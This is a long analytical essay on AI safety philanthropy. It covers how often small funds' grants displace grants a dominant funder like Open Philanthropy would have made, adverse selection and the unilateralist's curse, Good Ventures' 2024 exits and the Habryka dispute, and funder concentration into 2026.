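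The other funders in the first round include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If the LTFF puts in $2.8 million of a $20 million round, it pays $7,000 towards a $50,000 project that all the funders want to support. The others would have paid for the whole project without the LTFF, so they fully offset its $7,000.

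## Small funds as a backstop for rejected and overlooked work

When several funders want to support a project, as in the Lightcone example, a small fund's contribution mostly saves the others money. A *backstop* avoids this by paying for good work that the dominant funder rejected, overlooked or could not support, so most of its money adds to the projects' budgets. But there may be a good reason that no other funder has supported a project, so a backstop has to judge quality more carefully, even though displacement is less of a concern.

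### Why the dominant funder didn't pay

Both the offset rate and the evidence about quality depend on why the project has no grant:

| Reason | Likely offset rate | What it reveals about quality |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant funder judged the project below its bar | About 0, unless the bar falls | A bad sign, at least for a donor with similar values |
| Nobody there has seen it | The chance that it would have applied later and succeeded | Nothing |
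| It is too small to be worth processing | Low, unless the dominant funder has a programme for small grants | Nothing |
| Staff disagree with the research approach | About 0 | Depends on whose judgement the donor trusts |
| It could harm the funder's reputation | About 0 | Little about the work, but something about its risks to others |

A project that Open Philanthropy has not seen can still have a positive offset rate. Suppose the project had a 30% chance of reaching Open Philanthropy within a year, and a 50% chance of approval if it did. The offset rate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so a $50,000 grant from a small fund adds an average of $42,500 to the project's budget.

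Many projects were too small for Open Philanthropy. According to a public Q&A by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants of less than about $300,000. A grantmaker who can investigate 50 applications a year could give away $15 million in grants of that size, but only $2.5 million in grants of $50,000. Many individual donors also avoided small projects, because gifts to a person or a group without charity status were not tax-deductible. The LTFF could fund these people and groups through its host charity.

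Even small grants can be offset. Open Philanthropy had its own programme of career-transition grants for individuals. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a 2024 comment to Linch that the LTFF should ideally leave most of these grants to Open Philanthropy and explore what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund.

A small fund can differ most from the dominant funder when people disagree about research, provided its own decisions don't require a consensus. The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, so one enthusiastic manager could get a grant approved. For example, scores of 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5 average 2.5, which was the threshold in 2020.

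Reputational risk is harder to deal with because the damage can spread. If a small fund supports something that embarrasses the whole field, the dominant funder may suffer despite having refused to pay for it. Linch said the LTFF tolerated more of this risk than most funders but tried not to pass it on to the wider community. (The question became more pressing in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas.)

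### Adverse selection

A donor who arrives after better-informed funders have chosen may find that the remaining projects are worse than average. This is *adverse selection*. Suppose half of 100 projects are good, and the dominant funder reviews them all, accepting 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones:

| | Good projects | Bad projects | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 50 | 50 | 50% |
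| Accepted | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Rejected | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A rejected project therefore has a 20% chance of being good, against 50% for a project that nobody has reviewed.

Suppose a small fund reviews the rejected projects with the same accuracy and makes its mistakes independently. It approves 8 of the 10 good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones, so half of its grants go to good projects. If it instead reviews projects that nobody else has seen, 80% of its grants go to good projects.

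If a good project is worth 10 per dollar and a bad one is worth nothing, the small fund's dollar is worth 5 when it funds rejected projects and 8 when it finds new ones. The dominant funder's grants also average 8 per dollar. If its next grant is about as good as the others, a fully offset gift does more good than funding a rejected project with no offset.

Better information can reverse this. A donor who knows the applicants well enough to accept 95% of good projects and only 5% of bad ones would, on average, approve 9.5 good projects and 2 bad ones from the rejected group, so about 83% of the grants would be good. The LTFF's managers made a similar point in 2020, saying that a donor who knows an applicant personally may be better able than the fund to judge that person's abilities.

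Donors often can't tell whether the dominant funder has seen a project. If it has reviewed 80% of projects, only 30% of the unfunded ones are good, compared with about 47% if it has reviewed 20%. Donors should therefore be more wary of an unfunded project that is well known than of one that is obscure.

Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, gave the same warning, with anonymised examples of applications that a central funder had turned down. Other grantmakers or private donors later supported many of these projects. One academic's proposal looked like a new line of safety research until a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that such work was already common there. Another applicant sounded promising but had produced nothing with an earlier LTFF grant and had not explained why. In other cases Linch found serious problems with an applicant's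 character. Credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data would be an example of such a problem.

An outside donor would not have learned most of this from the application, and other funders often didn't think to ask the LTFF. The LTFF often kept its reasons private because they included confidential information, because publishing them could discourage good applicants, and because other funders might give a subjective judgement too much weight.

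Some donors assumed that the LTFF would approve a project and paid for it themselves because they could move faster. When one of the fund's managers checked, the LTFF had already rejected several of these projects, and the manager doubted that some of the others would have met its bar. The donors had expected to free up LTFF money for its next-best applicant, but the fund probably would not have spent money on these projects anyway.

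The LTFF usually rejected applications because it thought the likely results did not justify the cost, not because of misconduct, and another donor with more money or different priorities could reasonably disagree. Linch also described a case in which the LTFF was too cautious. Linch had been looking into some mild concerns about an applicant when another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the concerns came true.

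Funders can reduce this problem by asking each other what they know. The LTFF sometimes passed applications to other funders when applicants agreed, and in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) it reported referring two grants worth $120,000 to private donors. But sharing verdicts can spread mistakes. In the example above, a project that two funders have independently rejected has about a 6% chance of being good. If the second funder copied the first, the chance is still 20%, and a third funder that treats the two rejections as independent will be too pessimistic.

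A commenter from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, was less worried about bad grants and compared small grants to investments in start-ups, where one huge success can make up for many failures. If one project out of 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, funding them all does 600 units of net good. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. The commenter agreed that careful screening would matter much more in that case.

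The commenter thought the best projects did much more good than the worst did harm. Even if so, that is a weak argument against screening when money is short. In the milder case, funding everything does an average of 6 units of good per grant, so a fund that can afford only ten grants will do better by choosing among projects, as long as its choices are better than chance.

### The unilateralist's curse

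A useless project wastes its funder's money, but a harmful one can hurt everybody, and it needs only one willing funder. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. The person who most overestimates the benefits is most likely to act, so harmful actions happen too often.

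In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the errors, which gives the chance that an error is below any given number. The chance that at least one of *N* people wrongly judges a harmful action to be good is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose a project has a value of −1 and funders' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

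| Number of funders | Chance that at least one pays for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Adding independent funders makes both harmful and good projects more likely to get funded. If a project's value is +1, a single funder wrongly refuses it 16% of the time, but four independent funders all refuse it only about 0.06% of the time.

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for people to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, though they may still disagree afterwards. Another is for each person to make their own estimate more cautious by asking how good the action would be if everyone else were less optimistic about it. In an example where the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold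 rises to 1.

The other remedy is for each person to leave the decision to the group, even if they disagree. The group might follow an existing rule or hold a majority vote. Where a vote is impractical, each person can choose to act only if they think most of the others would approve.

If a small fund supports only what most other funders would support, it will often pay for projects that they would have funded anyway. So it makes sense for a backstop to defer to other funders mainly when a project could do serious harm. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers estimated that concern about the unilateralist's curse affected fewer than 10% of their decisions, though more in biosecurity, policy and community building. They worried, for example, that careless lobbying could make policymakers less willing to listen later, or that a badly run programme for high-school students could turn parents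 against the next one. The fund also said it would refuse any project it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that history gives mixed support to deference. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have helped in the past because people were otherwise too deferential. The second point may favour small funds in AI safety. When one funder supplies most of the money and others rely on its opinions, too much deference seems a more likely mistake than too little for ordinary research grants, which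 rarely do much harm if they fail.

### What the LTFF paid for

The LTFF approved 30% of the applications it received in the year to March 2023. Its 263 grants totaled about $9.1 million and averaged $34,600. That average was roughly a ninth of the smallest grant Open Philanthropy usually made in 2020. The LTFF believed it had made more small grants that year than any other longtermist or effective altruist funder.

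Some evidence suggests that small funds reached projects Open Philanthropy had missed. In EA Funds' August 2023 announcement of the matching offer, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund had supported projects that her organisation often thought valuable but "didn't encounter ourselves". Her account is useful because Open Philanthropy's response determines the offset rate, but she gave no figures.

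Other LTFF grants probably went to projects that another funder would have supported. Late in 2020, several applicants received money from another source just before the fund told them its decision. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, thought that as other funders expanded, good projects might find money even if the LTFF did not grow. If, for example, other funders would have provided a third of the $9.1 million, the projects would have gained about $6 million that they would not otherwise have received.

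A rule against funding Open Philanthropy's grantees would have reduced the overlap. In 2023, one commenter believed that applicants who had received, or might later receive, money from Open Philanthropy were ineligible for the LTFF by default. If so, the rule did not always apply, since the LTFF gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020. Excluding grantees would also be a crude filter, because it would reject a researcher whose new project Open Philanthropy had refused but admit one who had not yet applied there and would have succeeded.

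Some grants were instead meant partly to widen a group's range of funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) supported Ought, a nonprofit AI research group, for a second time partly for this reason. Ought might have got the same amount elsewhere, but it would have depended more on its existing supporters.

The Long-Term Future Fund followed its fictionalised examples of August 2023 with two lists of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The later list contained nine grants, worth $566,000 altogether. The smallest was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. The largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems will behave. Another was $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on AI governance, after other funders had paid for the earlier parts.

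All nine were below Open Philanthropy's usual minimum, so they seem to carry little risk of offset. But the list does not show whether Open Philanthropy or anyone else had considered them. One reader wanted to know which ones the LTFF had accepted. That information would have made the list more useful to a donor deciding whether to trust the LTFF's judgement.

### A more conventional fund

In 2020, Vollmer considered creating a second, more "mainstream" fund. Many donors found the LTFF's grants too speculative to judge, and Vollmer thought a fund for most of the established longtermist institutes would be a better introduction for these donors. But these institutes were the ones Open Philanthropy was most likely to know and support, so Vollmer expected the new fund's money to be highly fungible with Open Philanthropy's. One participant worried that raising money for such a fund could be manipulative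 if every dollar replaced one of Open Philanthropy's. Another replied that the fund could explain this openly.

The conventional fund could still be worthwhile for a donor who would otherwise give nothing to the field. If Open Philanthropy's next-best dollar is worth 8, the LTFF's more unusual grants would do more good only if they were worth more than 8 on average. Open Philanthropy's low offset rate on those grants doesn't show whether they are.

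Even a backstop can start to favour conventional grants if it relies on donors who want to understand where their money goes. One LTFF manager said in 2020 that pressure to make less risky grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. But the managers also said they got roughly twice as many complaints that the fund took too much risk as that it took too little, so a fund that took more risk might have had less money to give away.

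### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

In 2023, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) began supporting work that Open Philanthropy later wished it had supported sooner. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, runs the fund, which started that September, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. It pools money from several donors and aims to respond quickly to new opportunities in technical research, AI governance and the testing of AI systems. It has since raised over $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Since 2024 it has given $4.6 million to 46 projects through Manifund, an average of about $100,000 each.

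Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that staff were slow to expand their technical safety grants, even though they had already concluded that advances in AI were making this research more valuable. They described themselves as "playing catch-up" and were glad that AISTOF had been making some independent grants in the area before Coefficient Giving scaled up its own in 2025.

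Linch had noticed the same gap in late 2024, writing that Open Philanthropy funded relatively little technical AI safety work compared with the rest of its portfolio on catastrophic risks. Linch thought that when a promising new area appeared, other funders often weren't interested or took 6 to 24 months to start making grants.

If the dominant funder is merely slow, a small fund's grant may bring a project forward and displace a later grant. Let *d* be the share of a project's value that survives the wait, and suppose the dominant funder's other projects lose value at the same rate. Without the small fund, the project starts late and is worth *dp*. With the small fund, it starts now and is worth *p*, and the dominant funder later spends its freed dollar on something worth *db*. The small fund's dollar is therefore worth

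*p* − *d*(*p* − *b*).

This is the offset formula with *d* in place of *r*. With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, a grant is worth 8.6 if 70% of the project's value would have survived the wait, and the full 10 if none would have. Some opportunities do disappear. JueYan Zhang's profile on Manifund lists $13,000 to help an American doctoral student move to Britain for a temporary job in the government's technology department. A larger funder arriving a year later probably could not have recreated that opportunity.

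Open Philanthropy's statement is good evidence that it left a gap, since funders have little reason to admit to mistakes they didn't make. The statement is weaker evidence that AISTOF filled the gap well, because Open Philanthropy was appealing for more donors at the time and praised the fund for working in the area, but didn't describe the results of any particular grant.

AISTOF once worked only where larger funders were absent, but it later joined OpenAI, Microsoft and others in backing the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme from Britain's AI Security Institute. Because the programme has so many wealthy backers, AISTOF's contribution is more likely to replace money that someone else would have provided.

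### How the grants turned out

In 2023, Asya Bergal, the LTFF's outgoing chair, named seven grantees whose grants looked "great" in hindsight. They included Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. But Open Philanthropy has also supported MATS, so the programme's success doesn't show what the LTFF achieved by funding projects that nobody else would fund.

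Manifold Markets, a website for betting on future events, is a better example. It was also on Bergal's list, and the commenter from Manifund recalled that it had looked "pretty sketchy" when it first sought money. The start-up programme Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas both turned it down. A donor who deferred to those refusals would not have funded it. But there is no sign that Open Philanthropy had also refused it.

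Seven successes are hard to interpret when the LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a strategy in which most grants achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success makes up for the rest. That strategy should produce a short list of successes if it works, but the chair of almost any large fund could probably name seven good grants. Linch's examples include some of the failures. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection in these examples was that the LTFF had already funded the applicant once and found the results mediocre.

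There is even less evidence about the projects the LTFF rejected. In 2020 its managers knew of none that had turned out really well, but they had not checked systematically and would have heard only about those that someone else funded. They required progress reports from grantees and looked back informally at controversial grants, but they did not routinely write down forecasts to test later.

The LTFF's scores would allow a better test, similar to the study of UK lottery grants. An evaluator could compare applicants just above the funding bar with those just below it. Counting how many in each group found other money would help to estimate the offset rate, including offsets by funders other than Open Philanthropy. Comparing the groups' work over the next few years would show whether the extra money led to useful research, though this would be weak evidence about the LTFF's highest-scoring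 grants, which may have done most of the good.

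## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas and the call for more funders, 2024–2025

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near term. Small funds could learn from this which areas had work that the dominant funder would not pay for. They also had much less reason to doubt the quality of that work than after an ordinary rejection, because Good Ventures said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

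The cuts came to less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. But neither organisation published a list, as Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, pointed out, so donors and grantees had to piece one together. Charities working on wild animals and on farmed shrimp and insects lost support. In AI safety and related fields, Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed four kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

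- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
- work on problems that would remain even if AI did what people intended, such as whether AI systems can be sentient and how to regulate explosive growth;
- the rationality community, which tries to improve how people reason and includes MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong;
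- high-school outreach, such as the programme Non-Trivial.

Other groups lacked Good Ventures' money for different reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and foundations cannot pay for political campaigns. Some work fell below Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. Donors therefore still had to find out why a group had no grant from Good Ventures.

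### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures said that each new cause took a lot of its leaders' time and that rapid expansion had overextended them. Many EA Forum readers suspected that the real reason was fear of bad publicity. Dustin Moskovitz replied there that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, and that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money.

Moskovitz spent some energy on nearly every cause, and found it harder when he lacked conviction. He had thought long about whether to fund insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and was still not convinced. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over. He also wanted more control over what his money supported, and did not want to find he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

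One reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent fund, which could then support unusual work without involving Moskovitz. He had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would hold Good Ventures responsible anyway. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later backed a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city still associated him with the attorney. If he was right, a small fund financed by Good Ventures could not easily take over the areas Good Ventures had left, and would need other donors to do so.

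### Gifts with almost no offset

A gift to an area the dominant funder will not support has an offset rate near zero, because the funder has no planned grant there to reduce. With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, a small fund's dollar to a project that Good Ventures would have funded in full was worth 8 before Good Ventures withdrew and 10 afterward.

The higher bar of 2023 had a similar effect, but it excluded the projects Open Philanthropy ranked lowest. An exit from a whole area also removes support from projects far above the bar, so a small fund could expect to find better projects to support. Todd, who had helped choose grants in the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that many groups in the excluded categories could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. Todd estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in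 that round. If returns are logarithmic, cutting the available money to a quarter makes the next dollar four times as valuable. Todd's range is lower, perhaps because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already filled some of the best funding gaps.

Small donors' gifts became more valuable because Good Ventures had left good work unfunded, so the field as a whole did not gain. Suppose Good Ventures moves a dollar from a project that does 10 units of good per dollar to one that does 8. The field loses 2 units unless a small donor moves a dollar from the second project to the first, which restores the original total.

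The offset rate is not exactly zero, because other funders may respond and Good Ventures can change its mind. In October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. Good Ventures could then offset any 2024 gift that a grantee still held in reserve.

### What other donors replaced

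Five months after the announcement, Tremlett asked organisations on the EA Forum whether they had lost money and found new donors. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of Jed McCaleb, had stepped in for several animal welfare groups, but other groups had found much less:

| Group or work affected | Position in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Navigation Fund filling the gap through 2026 |
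| Shrimp Welfare Project | Navigation Fund planned to fill the gap through at least 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, insect welfare | Navigation Fund committed through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, digital sentience | Some new money, no long-term commitments |
| Arthropoda Foundation, for research on insect sentience | Only partly replaced |
| Leaf, for high-school students | No new funder known |

The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its money. The Navigation Fund's plan covered roughly one year after Open Philanthropy's grant ran out, so the charity was exchanging one dominant funder for another. Further donations could still do a lot of good because large grants covered the charity's overheads, leaving extra money to go straight to electrical stunners, which make shrimp slaughter more humane. This is an exception to the usual rule that the marginal dollar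 does less good than the average one.

In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away over $19 million in the round Todd described, more than the $5–15 million it had planned. But Lightcone still had what Todd called a major shortfall, and Non-Trivial needed $1 million. Because of Todd's article, one reader sold an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to have money ready to donate.

Open Philanthropy also looked for replacement donors. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, wrote in November 2024 (in *lukeprog's Quick takes*) that Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to catastrophic risk work in the past year. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka put Good Ventures' giving at about $600 million a year, so grantees lost at most about $30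 million a year across all causes because of the exits. Other donors may have given that much in total, but not necessarily to the groups that lost funding.

### Habryka's charge

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought the announced exits were only part of the problem. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a grant had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

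In an earlier comment, which a reader reposted in Tremlett's discussion, Habryka argued that these limits shaped how grantees behaved. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre, and could not admit this publicly because doing so might embarrass Moskovitz. He said organisations therefore had to guess what was acceptable, and would quietly lose their funding if they guessed wrong. Habryka described some of this as speculation, and his organisation, Lightcone, had lost funding.

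Fear of losing Good Ventures' support could lead a grantee to refuse other funders' money, even if Good Ventures would not have minded. Suppose a think tank gets $800,000 of its $1 million budget from Good Ventures, and a small fund offers it $100,000 to work with conservative lawmakers. If the think tank sees a 20% chance that the project would lead Good Ventures to withdraw its support, the expected loss is $160,000, so it turns the offer down. Good Ventures would not have offset the small fund's gift, but the gift is too small to cover the expected loss.

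Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, called the claim about right-of-centre policy work false but gave no evidence. Another commenter, Max Nadeau, cited Open Philanthropy's support for a think tank that worked with conservative politicians in Norway. Habryka answered that the claim was about American politics. He then had an AI model check 151 grants from 2024, and it found none to a right-of-centre American policy group.

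Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor, asked for the same search on the left. The model named 11 grants, about 7% of the total by number and 4% by value. Kaufman doubted several of them. Two went to groups that want cities to allow more housing, which has supporters in both parties, and others supported animal welfare or global health. None of the 11 was an AI grant, so the exercise provides little evidence about AI policy.

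Muehlhauser replied that nearly all the American work Open Philanthropy supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that many of its grantees regularly dealt with Republicans. He said Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that the boundaries were fuzzy and much less strict than Habryka claimed. He added that Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. He thought the work was limited by a lack of good projects rather than a lack of money.

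This confirms that there was a limit and that outsiders did not know about it, though it contradicts the broadest version of Habryka's claim. A shortage of projects is weak evidence that the limit did no harm, since people may not start a group if they expect the largest funder to refuse it. Another commenter, Jason, did not criticise Good Ventures for having preferences but thought it should state them. Someone who cared about an excluded area might then choose to earn money and donate to it instead of looking for a job there.

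Habryka also complained about how the field had come to depend on one funder. Open Philanthropy had declined his request to help pay for developing Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to let more large donors give to AI safety and related causes. He said its staff had also discouraged him from working on the idea. One reader thought Jaan Tallinn, who already used Habryka's grantmaking systems, was the natural person to fund it. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. He wanted more funders too, partly because he thought his power over grants came from the lack of alternatives.

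### Deliberately funding what others neglect

Ariel Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* proposes that small donors compare how the largest funders divide their money with how the donors themselves would divide it, then give everything to the cause with the biggest shortfall.

In Simnegar's example, Alice and nine other managers each invest $1 million of a shared portfolio. Alice wants the portfolio to be 70% stocks and 30% bonds, but the others buy only stocks. If she splits her own million 70/30, the portfolio is 97% stocks, while if she puts it all into bonds, the portfolio is 90% stocks, the closest she can get to her target. Similarly, Simnegar would give the largest share of the effective altruism community's money to work on the long-term future, and a substantial part to reducing suffering in the near term, but preferred to donate only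 to animal welfare because it seemed more underfunded.

Kaufman thought this was somewhat uncooperative. In his example, 100 managers have equal budgets. Fifty want only stocks, and fifty want an even split between stocks and bonds. If everyone follows their own view, the combined portfolio is 75% stocks and 25% bonds, which Kaufman thought was about right if the two groups were equally likely to be correct. If the second group counterbalances by buying only bonds, the combined portfolio is 50–50, exactly what that group wanted, and the first group's opinion has no effect.

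Counterbalancing also rewards secrecy, because a manager whose plans are unknown can adjust to everyone else without letting them do the same. Kaufman worried that Open Philanthropy might hide its grants or that donors might lie in surveys about where they gave. Simnegar agreed that these would be terrible habits, but thought the temptation came from any attempt to avoid having one's gifts offset. A donor who refused to counterbalance while others did would have less than a fair share of influence.

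Kaufman's two groups are the same size. When one funder is much larger, it has the advantage. Suppose the dominant funder has $95 million and wants the field to spend 90% on technical research and 10% on policy, while a small fund has $5 million and wants an even split:

| How the funders choose | Technical research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own view | $88m | $12m |
| Only the small fund counterbalances | $85.5m | $14.5m |
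| Both counterbalance | $90m | $10m |

In the last case, the small fund gives all its money to policy and the dominant funder cuts its own policy grants to $5 million, so funding ends up divided exactly as the dominant funder wanted. Counterbalancing helps a small fund only if the dominant funder does not adjust its own grants in response. A public decision to stay out of an area is about the best assurance of this that a small fund can get.

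Kaufman made an exception for the areas Good Ventures had left. It had withdrawn to limit the number of controversies it took on, not because Open Philanthropy thought those areas should get less money, and Moskovitz had said he was in favour of others funding them. So a donor who funds them is not undoing anyone's considered judgement about how much they should get. The exception is less clear for insect welfare, where Moskovitz's doubts were partly about whether the money would do enough good, though he had invited more committed donors to take over that area too.

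A commenter raised a practical problem with the rule. Many people outside effective altruism already fund the protection of democracy, so it looks badly neglected only if one counts effective altruist money alone. A donor should look at a cause's funding from all sources before concluding that the next dollar will do unusual good.

### The claim of two to five times

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, publicly asked for new donors to AI safety. It said the grants it could recommend to them were typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It said it wanted new donors because Good Ventures had declined some good projects, grantees needed other sources of money, Coefficient Giving had its own blind spots, and the field received little philanthropy overall.

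It gave no method for the estimate. The treatment of matching money could make a large difference, because some of the recommended gifts would lead Good Ventures to give more. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth 8, a gift that is twice as good must be worth 16, and one that is five times as good must be worth 40. The project itself would then need to be worth the following amount per dollar:

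| Claimed multiple | No match | One-to-one match | One-to-one match, treated as free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

The last column leaves out what Good Ventures' matching dollar would have achieved elsewhere. This would make a matched gift to an ordinary project appear twice as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, when it would be just as good. Nothing in the appeal indicates that Open Philanthropy made this mistake, but a reader cannot rule it out.

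Open Philanthropy knew Good Ventures' marginal grants better than anyone else did, but it also wanted to attract donors. Todd's figure of 1.5 to 3 times gives some support to the lower part of Open Philanthropy's range, though it was one grant recommender's rough impression of a narrower set of groups. The multiple should shrink as new donors fund the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy offered tailored advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year, so someone with $50,000 to give would probably have to find such projects alone.

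### When the source of money matters

The appeal's most distinctive argument is that money from different donors may not be interchangeable in policy work. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.

This changes the cost of an offset. Let *p*′ be the value of the new donor's dollar to the group and *p* the value of Good Ventures' dollar to it. A gift is then worth

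*p*′ − *r*(*p* − *b*).

Replacing the dominant funder's money can be a good result in itself. Suppose a European donor's dollar is worth 12 to a think tank in Brussels, while Good Ventures' dollar is worth only 9 because American money makes the group less credible there. With *b* = 8, the European gift is worth 12 if Good Ventures does not respond and 11 if it withdraws a dollar for every dollar given. If both dollars were worth 9, the fully offset gift would be worth 8.

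But additional funders may not bring independent judgement. Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so a group funded by three of them might still need to persuade the same adviser. According to Muehlhauser, the other funders turned down most of its recommendations, which suggests they did not simply follow its advice. Open Philanthropy also welcomed advisers that worked independently of it, including Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

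### Grantees that set their own limits

Many of Open Philanthropy's main grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Open Philanthropy itself had worried in 2017 about supplying more than half of a grantee's budget. It said the grantees' preference could create an implicit match, in which a dollar from another funder led to about a dollar from Good Ventures. It had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches for the same purpose.

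The implicit match exists only if the grantee is already at its limit, has a use for more money, and could get it from Good Ventures. Todd reported that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from one donor. Take such a group, with $800,000 from Good Ventures and $200,000 from others, that wants to bring Good Ventures' share down to half. Other donors now give it another $300,000:

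- If the group expands, its budget rises to $1.3 million and Good Ventures' share falls to about 62%. The group is still above its target, so the gift unlocks nothing and the offset rate is zero.
- If the group keeps its budget at $1 million, it can take $300,000 less from Good Ventures and reach its target at once. The offset rate is then 1.

A donor who hopes for a match should therefore ask what share of the group's funding now comes from Good Ventures, and whether the group plans to expand or to replace that money. Either may make the group more independent, but it can do more work only if it expands.

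### From one foundation to many donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a change that reflected its growing work with several donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The team that works with donors grew from 2 people to 10 in 2025. Money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million, about a fifth of the more than $1 billion it directed across all its causes.

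In late 2024, Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disagreed, especially about AI governance, where Habryka accepted that the share might be substantially lower. The later totals imply that other donors supplied around 15% of the money in 2024, which seems to support Muehlhauser. However, Habryka's estimate excluded gifts that donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice, and nobody has published a figure for those gifts.

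The same letter reports that technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A small fund that supported this research was more likely to displace Coefficient Giving's money in 2025 than in 2024.

The offset rate may no longer be close to zero, even in areas that Good Ventures will not enter. Coefficient Giving can recommend a conservative think tank to another donor, and if a small fund pays first, that donor can support something else. Suppose there was a 30% chance that such a donor would have covered the think tank's whole request. A $50,000 grant from the small fund then adds an average of $35,000 to the think tank's budget.

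## How concentrated AI safety funding is in 2026

Whether someone else would have paid for a project depends on how many other funders there are, how much they give and whether they decide separately. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation is a British one that pools money from more than a dozen donors. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work and now also makes grants. The GTR AI Safety Fund is a German investor's grant programme.

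| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on an old hiring page |
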